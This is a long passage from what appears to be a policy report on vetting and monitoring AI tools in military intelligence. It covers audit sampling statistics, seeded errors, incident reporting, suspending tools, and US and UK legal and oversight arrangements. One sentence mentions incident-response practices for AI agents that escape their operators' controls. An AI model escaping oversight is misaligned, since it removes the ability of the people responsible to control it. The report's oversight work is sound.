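Official guidance calls for monitoring but does not set numerical standards for it. The Department of Defense advises testers and users to set performance thresholds that trigger intervention. The Ministry of Defence requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", with extra checks by a relevant expert when a tool supports important or risky decisions. CSIS notes that the British requirement has not yet been made concrete in procurement. In January 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency was still exploring how to develop standard measures, according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA releases AI TEVV RFI* (2026).

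Suppose an all-source team's summariser writes thousands of cited claims a day, and the team accepts that 5 percent will be faulty. Each day an auditor checks 100 random claims against their sources and raises an alarm if ten or more are faulty. If p is the true share of faulty claims, the daily chance of an alarm is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed over k from 0 to 9

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from 100.

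| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 35 days |
| 7% | 16% | 6 days |
| 10% | 55% | 2 days |

The audit therefore raises a false alarm about once in 35 days. It has a 55 percent chance of catching a doubling of the error rate each day, and a 91 percent chance of catching it within three days. The false alarms are tolerable if an alarm leads to a second sample instead of a shutdown. When nothing is wrong, both samples would contain ten or more errors only about once in three and a half years. But after a real doubling, both would contain that many on only 30 percent of days, so a second sample with fewer than ten errors isn't enough to dismiss the alarm.

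Weekly totals are better for detecting small rises because they raise fewer false alarms. With 700 claims and an alarm at 47 errors, the team would get one or two false alarms a year and catch a rise from 5 to 7 percent in about 64 percent of weeks. Seven daily audits would catch that rise in 71 percent of weeks but raise a false alarm in 18 percent of normal weeks. The team can use the daily alarm for sudden failures and the weekly one for slow drift.

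These figures hold only if errors are independent and the auditor notices every one. One bad source could cause ten errors in a single report, so the auditor should take one claim from each of 100 reports. An auditor who notices only 60 percent of errors would find an error rate of 3 percent normally and 6 percent after a doubling, and the daily chance of catching the doubling would fall from 55 percent to 8 percent.

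### Seeded errors

A unit can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 72 percent. Suppose they also catch 120 real errors in the same month. A 60 percent catch rate implies about 200 real errors in total, of which they missed about 80. Across the interval, the number missed ranges from about 46 to 140.

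That interval is too wide to support a claim that reviewers catch at least 55 percent of errors. If their true rate is 60 percent, confirming the claim would take about 370 seeds. A fall to 22 of 50 the next month also wouldn't prove that the reviewers had become less careful. Fifty seeds are more useful for showing what kind of error people miss. If 15 of the 20 missed seeds are lost caveats, the unit can train reviewers to look for them.

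Seeded errors should copy mistakes the tool has made, because obvious ones inflate the catch rate. They should also be rare. Adding 50 seeded errors to 500 claims that already include 25 faulty ones would nearly triple the share of errors and might make reviewers unusually alert.

A seeded error is a false report inside a working intelligence system, so the unit needs several barriers between it and a real decision:

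- Someone outside the review team keeps a register of the seeds and stays on duty while any are in the queue.
- Each seed carries a hidden code, and software stops any item with that code from leaving the queue, whatever the reviewer decides.
- The screen identifies the seed as soon as the reviewer decides, before they can phone anyone about it.
- Databases, search functions and other AI tools can't read the queue.
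- At the end of the shift, the register's keeper accounts for every seed. If one is missing, the keeper warns everyone who received that shift's reports.

The unit should first test these barriers with a harmless item, such as a report about a fictional bakery. Even after testing, the barriers aren't strong enough for a live queue of target nominations, where one leaked seed could get someone killed. Reviewers of nominations should instead work through a past day's queue, with errors added, on a separate network. They will know it is a drill, so they will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in real work.

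### Signs that appear before harm

Audits and seeds take effort, but a unit can also spot trouble early in its ordinary records. Each sign in the table has a harmless explanation that the unit should check.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree with the tool more often | The tool has improved | Whether they still catch as many seeded errors |
| Reviews get shorter | Analysts know the screen better | Whether they still open the source image or report |
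| One sensor produces more alerts | More vehicles have arrived | Whether another sensor sees them too |
| One discipline keeps making the same correction | One specialist has a personal preference | Whether a second specialist makes the same correction independently |
| People use the tool for something new | They have found a use worth testing | Which decisions the output has already reached |

Rising agreement is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They want units to record rejections and the reasons for them. Suppose analysts accept 82 percent of the launcher tool's labels in March and 95 percent in June. If they caught 30 of 50 seeded errors in March but only 17 of 50 in June, they have probably stopped looking closely.

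An increase in alerts from one sensor may have a physical cause. The Department of Defense gives a dirty camera lens as an example of a condition that can make a model less effective. Someone can clean the lens in minutes, whereas retraining the model on images taken through the dirty lens would take much longer and would not fix the cause.

Corrections from a single discipline are easy to miss in an overall average. If a Russian linguist changes "will arrive" to "is due to arrive" in 14 of 20 translations, the tool has a serious fault that colleagues who don't read Russian can't see. The unit should therefore count corrections by discipline and by type.

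### Looking for missed targets

False alarms are easy to count because analysts check each alert and can see when the tool has mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher. A launcher that the tool misses creates no alert, so nobody knows about the miss unless another source reveals it. A fall in alerts could therefore mean that the launchers have left the district or that the enemy has learned to hide them.

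Random checks of unflagged image sections can find some of these misses, but slowly. In a month, the imagery cell's 5,000 images contain about 98,900 sections that the tool didn't flag, ten of which show launchers. Checking 500 of those sections at random takes about 83 minutes and has a 5 percent chance of finding at least one launcher.

Checking items that scored just below the alert threshold is more productive. On the earlier figures, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 would add about 4,000 alerts, including seven of the ten missed launchers. A random 500 of those alerts would take the same 83 minutes to review and would have about a 61 percent chance of including at least one launcher.

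This approach can't find launchers that the tool scores very low, such as those under an unfamiliar kind of netting. The cell should therefore keep checking some sections at random. Whenever another discipline confirms a launcher, for example through a signals report or a ground photograph, someone should also check the log to see whether the tool flagged that place.

### Reporting incidents across services

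CSET's 2025 study *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends a responsible AI officer in each military unit. The officer would record software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents, and would report incidents to a higher authority. Britain has similar posts at a higher level, and every major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. A British guide, *Principles into Practice*, makes reporting incidents and malfunctions part of monitoring. Ministry guidance for suppliers sets out how to escalate problems from development teams to senior officers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

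The American guidebook is for test teams and is more useful for detecting a fault than for deciding whom to call. British guidance is clearer about who is responsible, but a senior officer far from the imagery cell may not hear about a problem for days. CSET's proposal addresses this delay by putting someone in the unit.

An incident report should record:

- the tool's version, prompts, settings and data feeds
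- the input, its age and the output
- what the user did with the output and who received it
- how somebody discovered the error
- the harm, or the harm that somebody prevented

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026) sets rules for managing accidents and incidents, which it calls safety occurrences. A unit should decide in advance whether errors that analysts catch in time fall under these rules or go in a separate log. It should record them either way, because near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults.

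The services also need to share their logs. If the army, navy and air force each find that a tool missed a launcher on images from the same satellite, each may dismiss it as bad luck, but a shared log would show three similar cases. Every report should also go to a named person who has to reply. Otherwise the report may change nothing, as happened with the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

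A warning about a tool's failure can expose the source that revealed it. Suppose analysts learn from an intercept that the launcher tool missed two launchers in a quarry. The full report stays with people cleared to read the intercept, while other users receive a short warning: "Version 3 may miss launchers in quarries. Search quarries by eye." The warning leaves out the intercept, the place and the date, any of which could help the enemy work out whose radio the agency can hear. An enemy who saw the warning would still learn where to hide launchers, so only units that use the tool should receive it.

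The officer who protects the source should approve the wording, but within a fixed time, such as an hour. If the officer doesn't answer, the unit can send a vaguer warning: "Do not treat a lack of alerts from version 3 as evidence that an area is clear." Allies who aren't allowed to see the more specific warning can usually receive this one.

Correcting an agent takes more than deleting one false entry from its memory, because the agent may already have copied the entry into summaries or passed it to other agents. Richard and colleagues describe methods for tracing and repairing those copies, but note that harm can accumulate before every copy is corrected. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the agent's memory is simpler but erases everything useful the agent has learned since.

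### Suspending the tool

Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. Any analyst should be able to stop using it on their current case, and the head of the imagery cell should be able to suspend it for the whole cell. Only the commander who approved the tool should be able to restore it, after seeing the result of a retest.

Suspending a tool can also lead to deaths. In shadow running, the tool found 30 more launchers in a month than analysts working alone, so without it an air-defence battery could miss 30 warnings a month. If the cell knows where the fault lies, it should suspend the smallest part that contains the fault, such as one satellite's images or one version. If it doesn't know, it should first stop the uses that could cause irreversible harm.

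American policy requires that forces be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways, and the Department of Defense tells testers to assess that ability. A useful test is to order a suspension and time how long the order takes to reach the last user. A ship with a poor connection might keep running the faulty version for days, so it needs a radio message and someone on board who can switch the tool off.

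### Working without the tool

Some systems can switch to a fallback automatically. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance, in which software monitors a capable but sometimes erratic model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when, for example, an input is unlike anything in the training data. Testers then have to check the switching mechanism as well as both models. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider that person's attention, fatigue and response time.

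The Ministry of Defence puts more emphasis on practice and wants training to include difficult cases that force people back to their earlier methods. The imagery cell could work one shift a month without the tool and score its analysts on known cases. CSET goes further and proposes regular recertification for units that use such tools, with examinations for people involved in lethal operations.

The cell's intended-use statement already includes a fallback, searching a short list of priority sites by eye. Searching every image would take about nine hours a day at ten seconds a section, which two analysts could share if they had no other work. They would still find fewer launchers than the tool does, so the cell has to tell the battery, which can then move more often or ask for other sensors to watch the district.

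A targeting cell may be unable to keep up its pace when a tool is withdrawn. Georgetown's CSET reported that about 20 people using Maven in Army exercises matched a cell that had needed more than 2,000. If those 20 lose the software, the commander should accept fewer targets, because keeping the same number would leave almost no time to check each one.

Permanently withdrawing a tool doesn't remove its old output. Its labels may still be in databases, its sentences in other people's assessments, and its errors in the training data for the next model. If the software tagged every item with the version that produced it, analysts can find those items and recheck them, starting with any that still support a current target or warning. Without tags, they would have to search by date and guess which reports relied on the tool.

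## Who runs the vetting and what the law requires

Testing the launcher tool and monitoring it afterwards takes staff, money and someone with the authority to reject it. In the United States, Congress assigned some of this work in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. President Trump assigned more in a June 2026 memorandum known as NSPM-11.

### American duties and deadlines

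| Deadline | Duty | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Pentagon sets up a team to write a framework for assessing AI models | Section 1533 |
| 3 October 2026 | The Pentagon, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence submit common testing methods for review | NSPM-11 |
| 18 December 2026 | The intelligence community's chief information officer identifies AI tools that several agencies could reuse | Section 6602 |
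| 1 January 2027 | The Pentagon names an organisation to lead on each kind of AI application | Section 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the framework | Section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | The Pentagon has assessed all its major AI systems | Section 1533 |
| None | Intelligence agencies get testing standards and track how their AI performs | Sections 6602 and 6603 |

Section 1533 covers the Department of Defense. It requires a framework with performance standards and testing procedures, and it requires the assessment team to assess riskier uses in more depth. The full text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

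Section 1533 requires assessments only for "major" systems, which have at least 500 users in the department each year and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The number of users is a fair guide to how far an error could spread, but not to how much harm it could do. Maven easily has enough users. A targeting cell of 40 people with its own launcher tool does not, so the law would not require anyone to assess that tool, even though its errors could kill civilians.

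The law assigns AI, information technology and acquisition officials to the team. It doesn't name the operational test director or any intelligence agency, although the secretary of defense may add them. The team will also be short of time. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office. If 100 of those uses involved separate major systems, the department would have seven months to assess them all, or about two days per system.

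The Pentagon does not seem to have announced whether it set up the team by June. The congressional defence committees should know, because the law requires the department to brief them within 30 days of completing each step.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* (2025) requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards "in proportion to risk" for common uses, such as machine translation and object detection. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test a model before they buy it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025) requires intelligence agencies to adopt policies that promote sharing of code, models and model weights. It does not mention sharing test results, so one agency could give another a detector without any record of what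 it misses.

An Army brigade's launcher tool would come under the Pentagon's framework but not section 6603, which explicitly exempts organisations outside the intelligence community. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so both could apply to its tools.

NSPM-11 could reduce the duplication, because it calls for one set of testing methods across national security. But the methods were due in October to two White House officials, who review them before any publication, and some may be classified. Neither the White House nor the agencies seem to have said whether the methods were submitted. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for handling AI incidents that the NSA and two civilian agencies issued in October. These don't fulfil the order, because they are voluntary,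 apply to developers, and deal with agents that escape their operators' controls.

In the memorandum, the White House calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. This would help testers directly, because a unit with such a contract would learn of a new model before its analysts noticed different answers.

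### Which rules officials can waive

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a team to remove barriers to AI and gave it the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. He listed test and evaluation among the barriers, according to the War Department. The team cannot waive section 1533, because it is statute. It could presumably waive the requirement for an independent test set, which is in a department manual, or the responsible AI tenets, which are only in a memo.

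The intelligence bill for 2027 would put one important set of rules into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that section 603 would codify Directive 203, the source of the tradecraft standards used to score written assessments. Other sections would require:

- a review of how intelligence agencies use AI in lethal targeting, with policies to reduce the risks it finds (702)
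- guidance on AI agents, and a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence and control agents' access to information (703)
- reports to Congress on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them (705)
- labels on AI output that informs lethal targeting (706)

The labels would help with the strike planner's worry that alerts from the launcher tool will reach the targeting queue inside analysts' reports. But according to the committee's summary, none of these sections sets a pass mark or requires an accuracy test. The bill would also abolish the intelligence community's chief data officer, an odd choice a few months after an outdated record led to a missile strike on a school. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August 2026, and it would take effect only after both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

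### The renamed AI office

In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, following an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mean that the office has systems more intelligent than people. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes continue and that the order doesn't require changes to existing regulations or contracts. Section 1533 still names the chief digital and AI officer, currently Cameron Stanley, as head of the assessment team.

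It has become harder to find out who else is responsible. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only Stanley and a deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said the director appointed in the summer had left the post. If users don't know who the director is either, an analyst who finds a fault in Maven may not know who can suspend the faulty part for everyone.

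An earlier reorganisation may matter more. In August 2025 the office moved from the deputy secretary of defense to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* reports that some analysts feared the move would create new bureaucratic barriers to fielding AI. The move raises a different problem for vetting, because an official who has to meet a fielding target is badly placed to defend a test that would delay fielding. The same under secretary now oversees the office that promotes AI, the team that removes barriers to it and the policy for developmental testing, which looks for faults during a system's design.

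### Who does what

| Body | Part in vetting | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Service test organisations | Plan and run tests of their own service's systems | Another service's conditions |
| Director of operational test and evaluation | Sets policy for realistic testing, and approves test plans for major programmes | Small tools that units adopt themselves |
| Super Intelligence Office | Writes AI policy and guidance, runs Maven, heads the section 1533 team | Detailed tests of particular uses, which it leaves to the services and agencies |
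| Defense Intelligence Agency | Validates how simulations portray foreign forces, and is building the replacement for the old target database | Whether a unit's tool reads the new database correctly |
| Discipline managers, such as NGA for geospatial intelligence and the NSA for signals | Set standards for their own discipline | Errors that arise when a tool combines sources |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Sets tradecraft standards and, through its AI officer, testing standards | Military units outside the intelligence community |

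GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the first two roles, though mostly for weapons. The main risk is in the table's last column. NGA could accredit a detector, the NSA could approve a translation tool, and the Army could test the map that displays their output, without anyone testing whether the map treats a copied report as a second source. The school in Minab was on a target list because of a database entry that several organisations used and nobody corrected.

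### One discipline's accreditation pilot

NGA runs the best-known vetting scheme for a single intelligence discipline. It announced the pilot, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, in June 2024. Accreditation covers a programme's methods, so units still have to validate each model for their own use.

Geospatial intelligence is an easier place to start than human intelligence, because its test cases have more reliable answers and the agency has years of analysts' labels.

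However, the agency had a stake in the outcome. It had taken over Project Maven's detectors in 2023, so when the pilot began it was accrediting the kind of model it also ran. Adding a reviewer from the Army or the NSA to each accreditation panel would take little effort and make a favourable decision more convincing.

The agency does not seem to have published how many models it has accredited, refused or sent back since 2024. Even with those figures, someone would have to compare how accredited and unaccredited models perform in the field to tell whether accreditation works. If 10 percent of accredited models and 30 percent of the others failed a unit's own validation, detecting the difference reliably would take about 62 models of each kind. A pilot is unlikely to have that many, so the agency and the services would need to pool their validation results for several years.

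### Britain and NATO

Britain relies on policy, while the United States has begun to legislate. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each major part of the ministry and refers the riskiest uses to ministers. It is therefore clearer who decides for a British unit than for an American one. But ministers can change the policy without a vote in Parliament, and it binds only the ministry and the armed forces, not MI6 or the signals agency GCHQ. A tool that GCHQ builds and the Army uses would therefore move between organisations with different rules, as would one that passes from the CIA to an American brigade.

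In 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed that companies selling AI tools to national security agencies complete a standard "system card" covering topics such as a tool's performance, security and legal risks. The agency would review this evidence before buying. A standard form makes it easier to compare products and spot omissions. The figures still come from the supplier, so an agency that receives a card for the launcher tool should rerun at least one of the reported tests on images the supplier has never had.

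NATO mostly sets common standards and leaves approval of national tools to its members. Its Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, and its revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for testing arrangements across the alliance. NATO also bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, and it has to act as the responsible authority for that system itself.

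Allies can use each other's test results more easily than each other's approval decisions. Poland learns little from hearing only that Britain approved a detector. But if Britain also reports which sensor, season and detector version it tested, and the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, Polish experts can apply their own limits and test only the conditions that differ.

### How many people the launcher tool needs

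The estimate below covers one service's first use of the launcher tool. It assumes that experts already have clearances and that the images are available.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the intended-use statement and limits | 9 panel members, 8 hours each | 72 |
| Label test images | 1,200 images, 3 analysts, 2 minutes each | 120 |
| Settle disputed labels | 180 images, 3 analysts, 10 minutes each | 90 |
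| Score drafted reports | 200 reports, 3 experts, 6 minutes each | 60 |
| Compare analysts with and without the tool | 20 analysts, 8 hours each | 160 |
| Shadow running | 30 days, 4 hours a day | 120 |
| Exercise | 6 evaluators, five 8-hour days | 240 |
| Build the tests, run them and analyse the results | 2 testers and a data scientist, 8 weeks | 960 |
| Test security | 2 people, 2 weeks | 160 |
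| **Total** | | **1,982** |

At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about one and a quarter person-years, or roughly $250,000 if a person-year costs $200,000. Testers and the data scientist account for almost half of it. The discipline experts are needed for fewer hours, but they are harder to spare because they have other work.

Keeping the tool approved takes staff too. If audits and seeded errors take eight hours a week, and the developer issues four new versions a year that each need 160 hours of retesting, the work takes nearly 1,060 hours a year, or two-thirds of one person's working time.

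The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division mainly writes guidance and supports others. If they did nothing else, ten people could vet about eight tools like this one a year or keep 15 approved, while three people could vet two a year.

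### Three ways to organise the work

This table shows the costs for three services that each want the launcher tool, if the testers' work and the security work, 1,120 hours in all, can be done once and shared. Each service would then spend another 100 hours running the shared tests on its own equipment.

| | One central body | Each discipline accredits its tools and shares the results | Experts in the units that use the tool |
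|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good, unless it reports to whoever is fielding the tool | Fair, because the discipline may have built the tool | Poor, because the experts work for the commander who wants it |
| Speed | Slow once a queue forms | Fast for tools of a familiar kind | Fastest for small changes |
| Coverage | Every kind of tool, but few in depth | Deep within one discipline, weak where sources combine | Strong on local conditions, uneven across the force |
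| Cost | About 4,000 hours | About 4,000 hours | About 5,900 hours |
| Secret data | Needs access to every discipline's secrets | Already holds its own | Often sees reports but not the original sources |

The intelligence discipline should lead the vetting of a detector, because NGA has the images and the people who can label them. Sharing NGA's work would save the services about a third of their hours. Units should spend their time on what NGA can't test, such as a ship's compressed images or analysts' habits on a night shift.

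The same arrangement would work badly for a platform such as Maven, since no discipline is responsible for the errors that arise between sources. A central team would be better suited to vetting such platforms, and it could also check a sample of the disciplines' accreditations. The team needn't be large, but it should not report to an official whose job is to field the same tools quickly. Section 1533 allows this division of labour. It combines a central framework with lead organisations that the secretary chooses partly for their expertise, and it lets the department use other agencies' assessments.

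A formal structure doesn't guarantee that sharing happens. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced during the gap. The council still has no charter that says how often it must meet.

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues that delay is itself a danger, and calls barriers to testing, data and security authorisation "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The launcher tool lends his argument some support. In shadow running it found 30 more launchers a month than analysts did alone, so the air-defence battery would miss between 360 and 540 warnings during a security authorisation that took 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon aims to prevent such delays by adopting new frontier models within 30 days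 of release. NSPM-11 similarly orders procurement that closes the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum prioritises speed of adoption, whereas the previous administration prioritised cautious governance.

But security authorisation caused the delay in that example. It is separate from testing whether the tool finds launchers, so cutting the number of testers wouldn't make it faster. Congress has imposed timelines on the officials who authorise cloud-hosted software, under section 1521 of the act described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

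Testing also gets blamed for delays that it only reveals. According to the GAO, weapons programmes often start with unrealistic plans that fail when a test exposes the problems. It recommends involving testers earlier and testing in short cycles. The department fully agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations.

Critics of the faster approach point to cuts in oversight and the loss of staff who do the checking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test director to eliminate functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff. In November 2025 he ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of a wider acquisition reform. The AI office has also lost many senior leaders and technical employees, according to DefenseScoop.

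KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But a project team should know who will monitor its tool well before anyone uses it.

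With fewer government testers, vendors' own results carry more weight. Contractors already conduct part of developmental testing, and they know their products best, but they also choose which results to emphasise. Senators from both parties have proposed reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The NSA has a key role in a government programme for testing models, but the programme is also voluntary, and the agency did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

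The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. For an update to an approved tool, the harm from waiting can be small. Suppose version 3 finds 90 launchers a month and version 4 should find 95. Holding version 4 back for half a month means missing two or three launchers. If version 4 has a fault that cuts its finds to 60, and the targeting cell takes half a month to notice, releasing it at once means missing 15 more than version 3 would have. Waiting is better if the chance of such a fault is above one in seven. A unit that has recorded how often past updates broke something can make a reasonable guess at that chance. This comparison counts only missed launchers, and a fault could also lead the cell to strike more fuel trucks.

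### Pre-approved tests and tiered review

Much of the work in the first vetting goes into building tests that later versions can reuse. If a discipline keeps an approved test set ready, testers can start on a new version the day it arrives. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a civilian parallel, NIST's service for testing models on hidden data. The Defense Innovation Unit wants an evaluation system that would also assess new models as they are released, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026).

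Reviewers can then spend their time where errors do the most harm. Sections 1533 and 6603 both call for risk-based assessment, so tiers like these would fit the law.

| Use | Before first use | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising public articles for an analyst who can open each source | Approved test set, and the team leader signs | Overnight rerun of the set |
| Showing analysts where to look | Approved set, the unit's own images and a month of shadow running | Rerun, 300 new images and a week of shadow running |
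| Nominating targets | Full panel, exercise and review by a body outside the chain of command | The old version stays in use until the full review ends |

The middle row fits within the 30-day target for an update. Labelling 300 new images and settling disputes takes about 53 hours of work, which three analysts can finish in less than three days. A week of shadow running brings the total to about ten days. That week would include only about 23 launchers, so it would reveal only a large fall in the detection rate.

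Vetting a tool for first use takes longer than 30 days because the shadow running alone lasts that long. A developer could shorten the wait by giving the agency its model before the public release. For target nomination, 30 days is too short for a full panel, an exercise and an outside review, so officials should openly exempt that use from the 30-day goal instead of letting units shorten the tests.

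Tiers also give people a reason to describe a risky use as a safe one, so the tier should depend on where the output ends up, regardless of the purpose the unit states. Somebody outside the unit should check the logs. If 10 percent of low-tier approvals belonged in a higher tier, a random check of 30 approvals would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.
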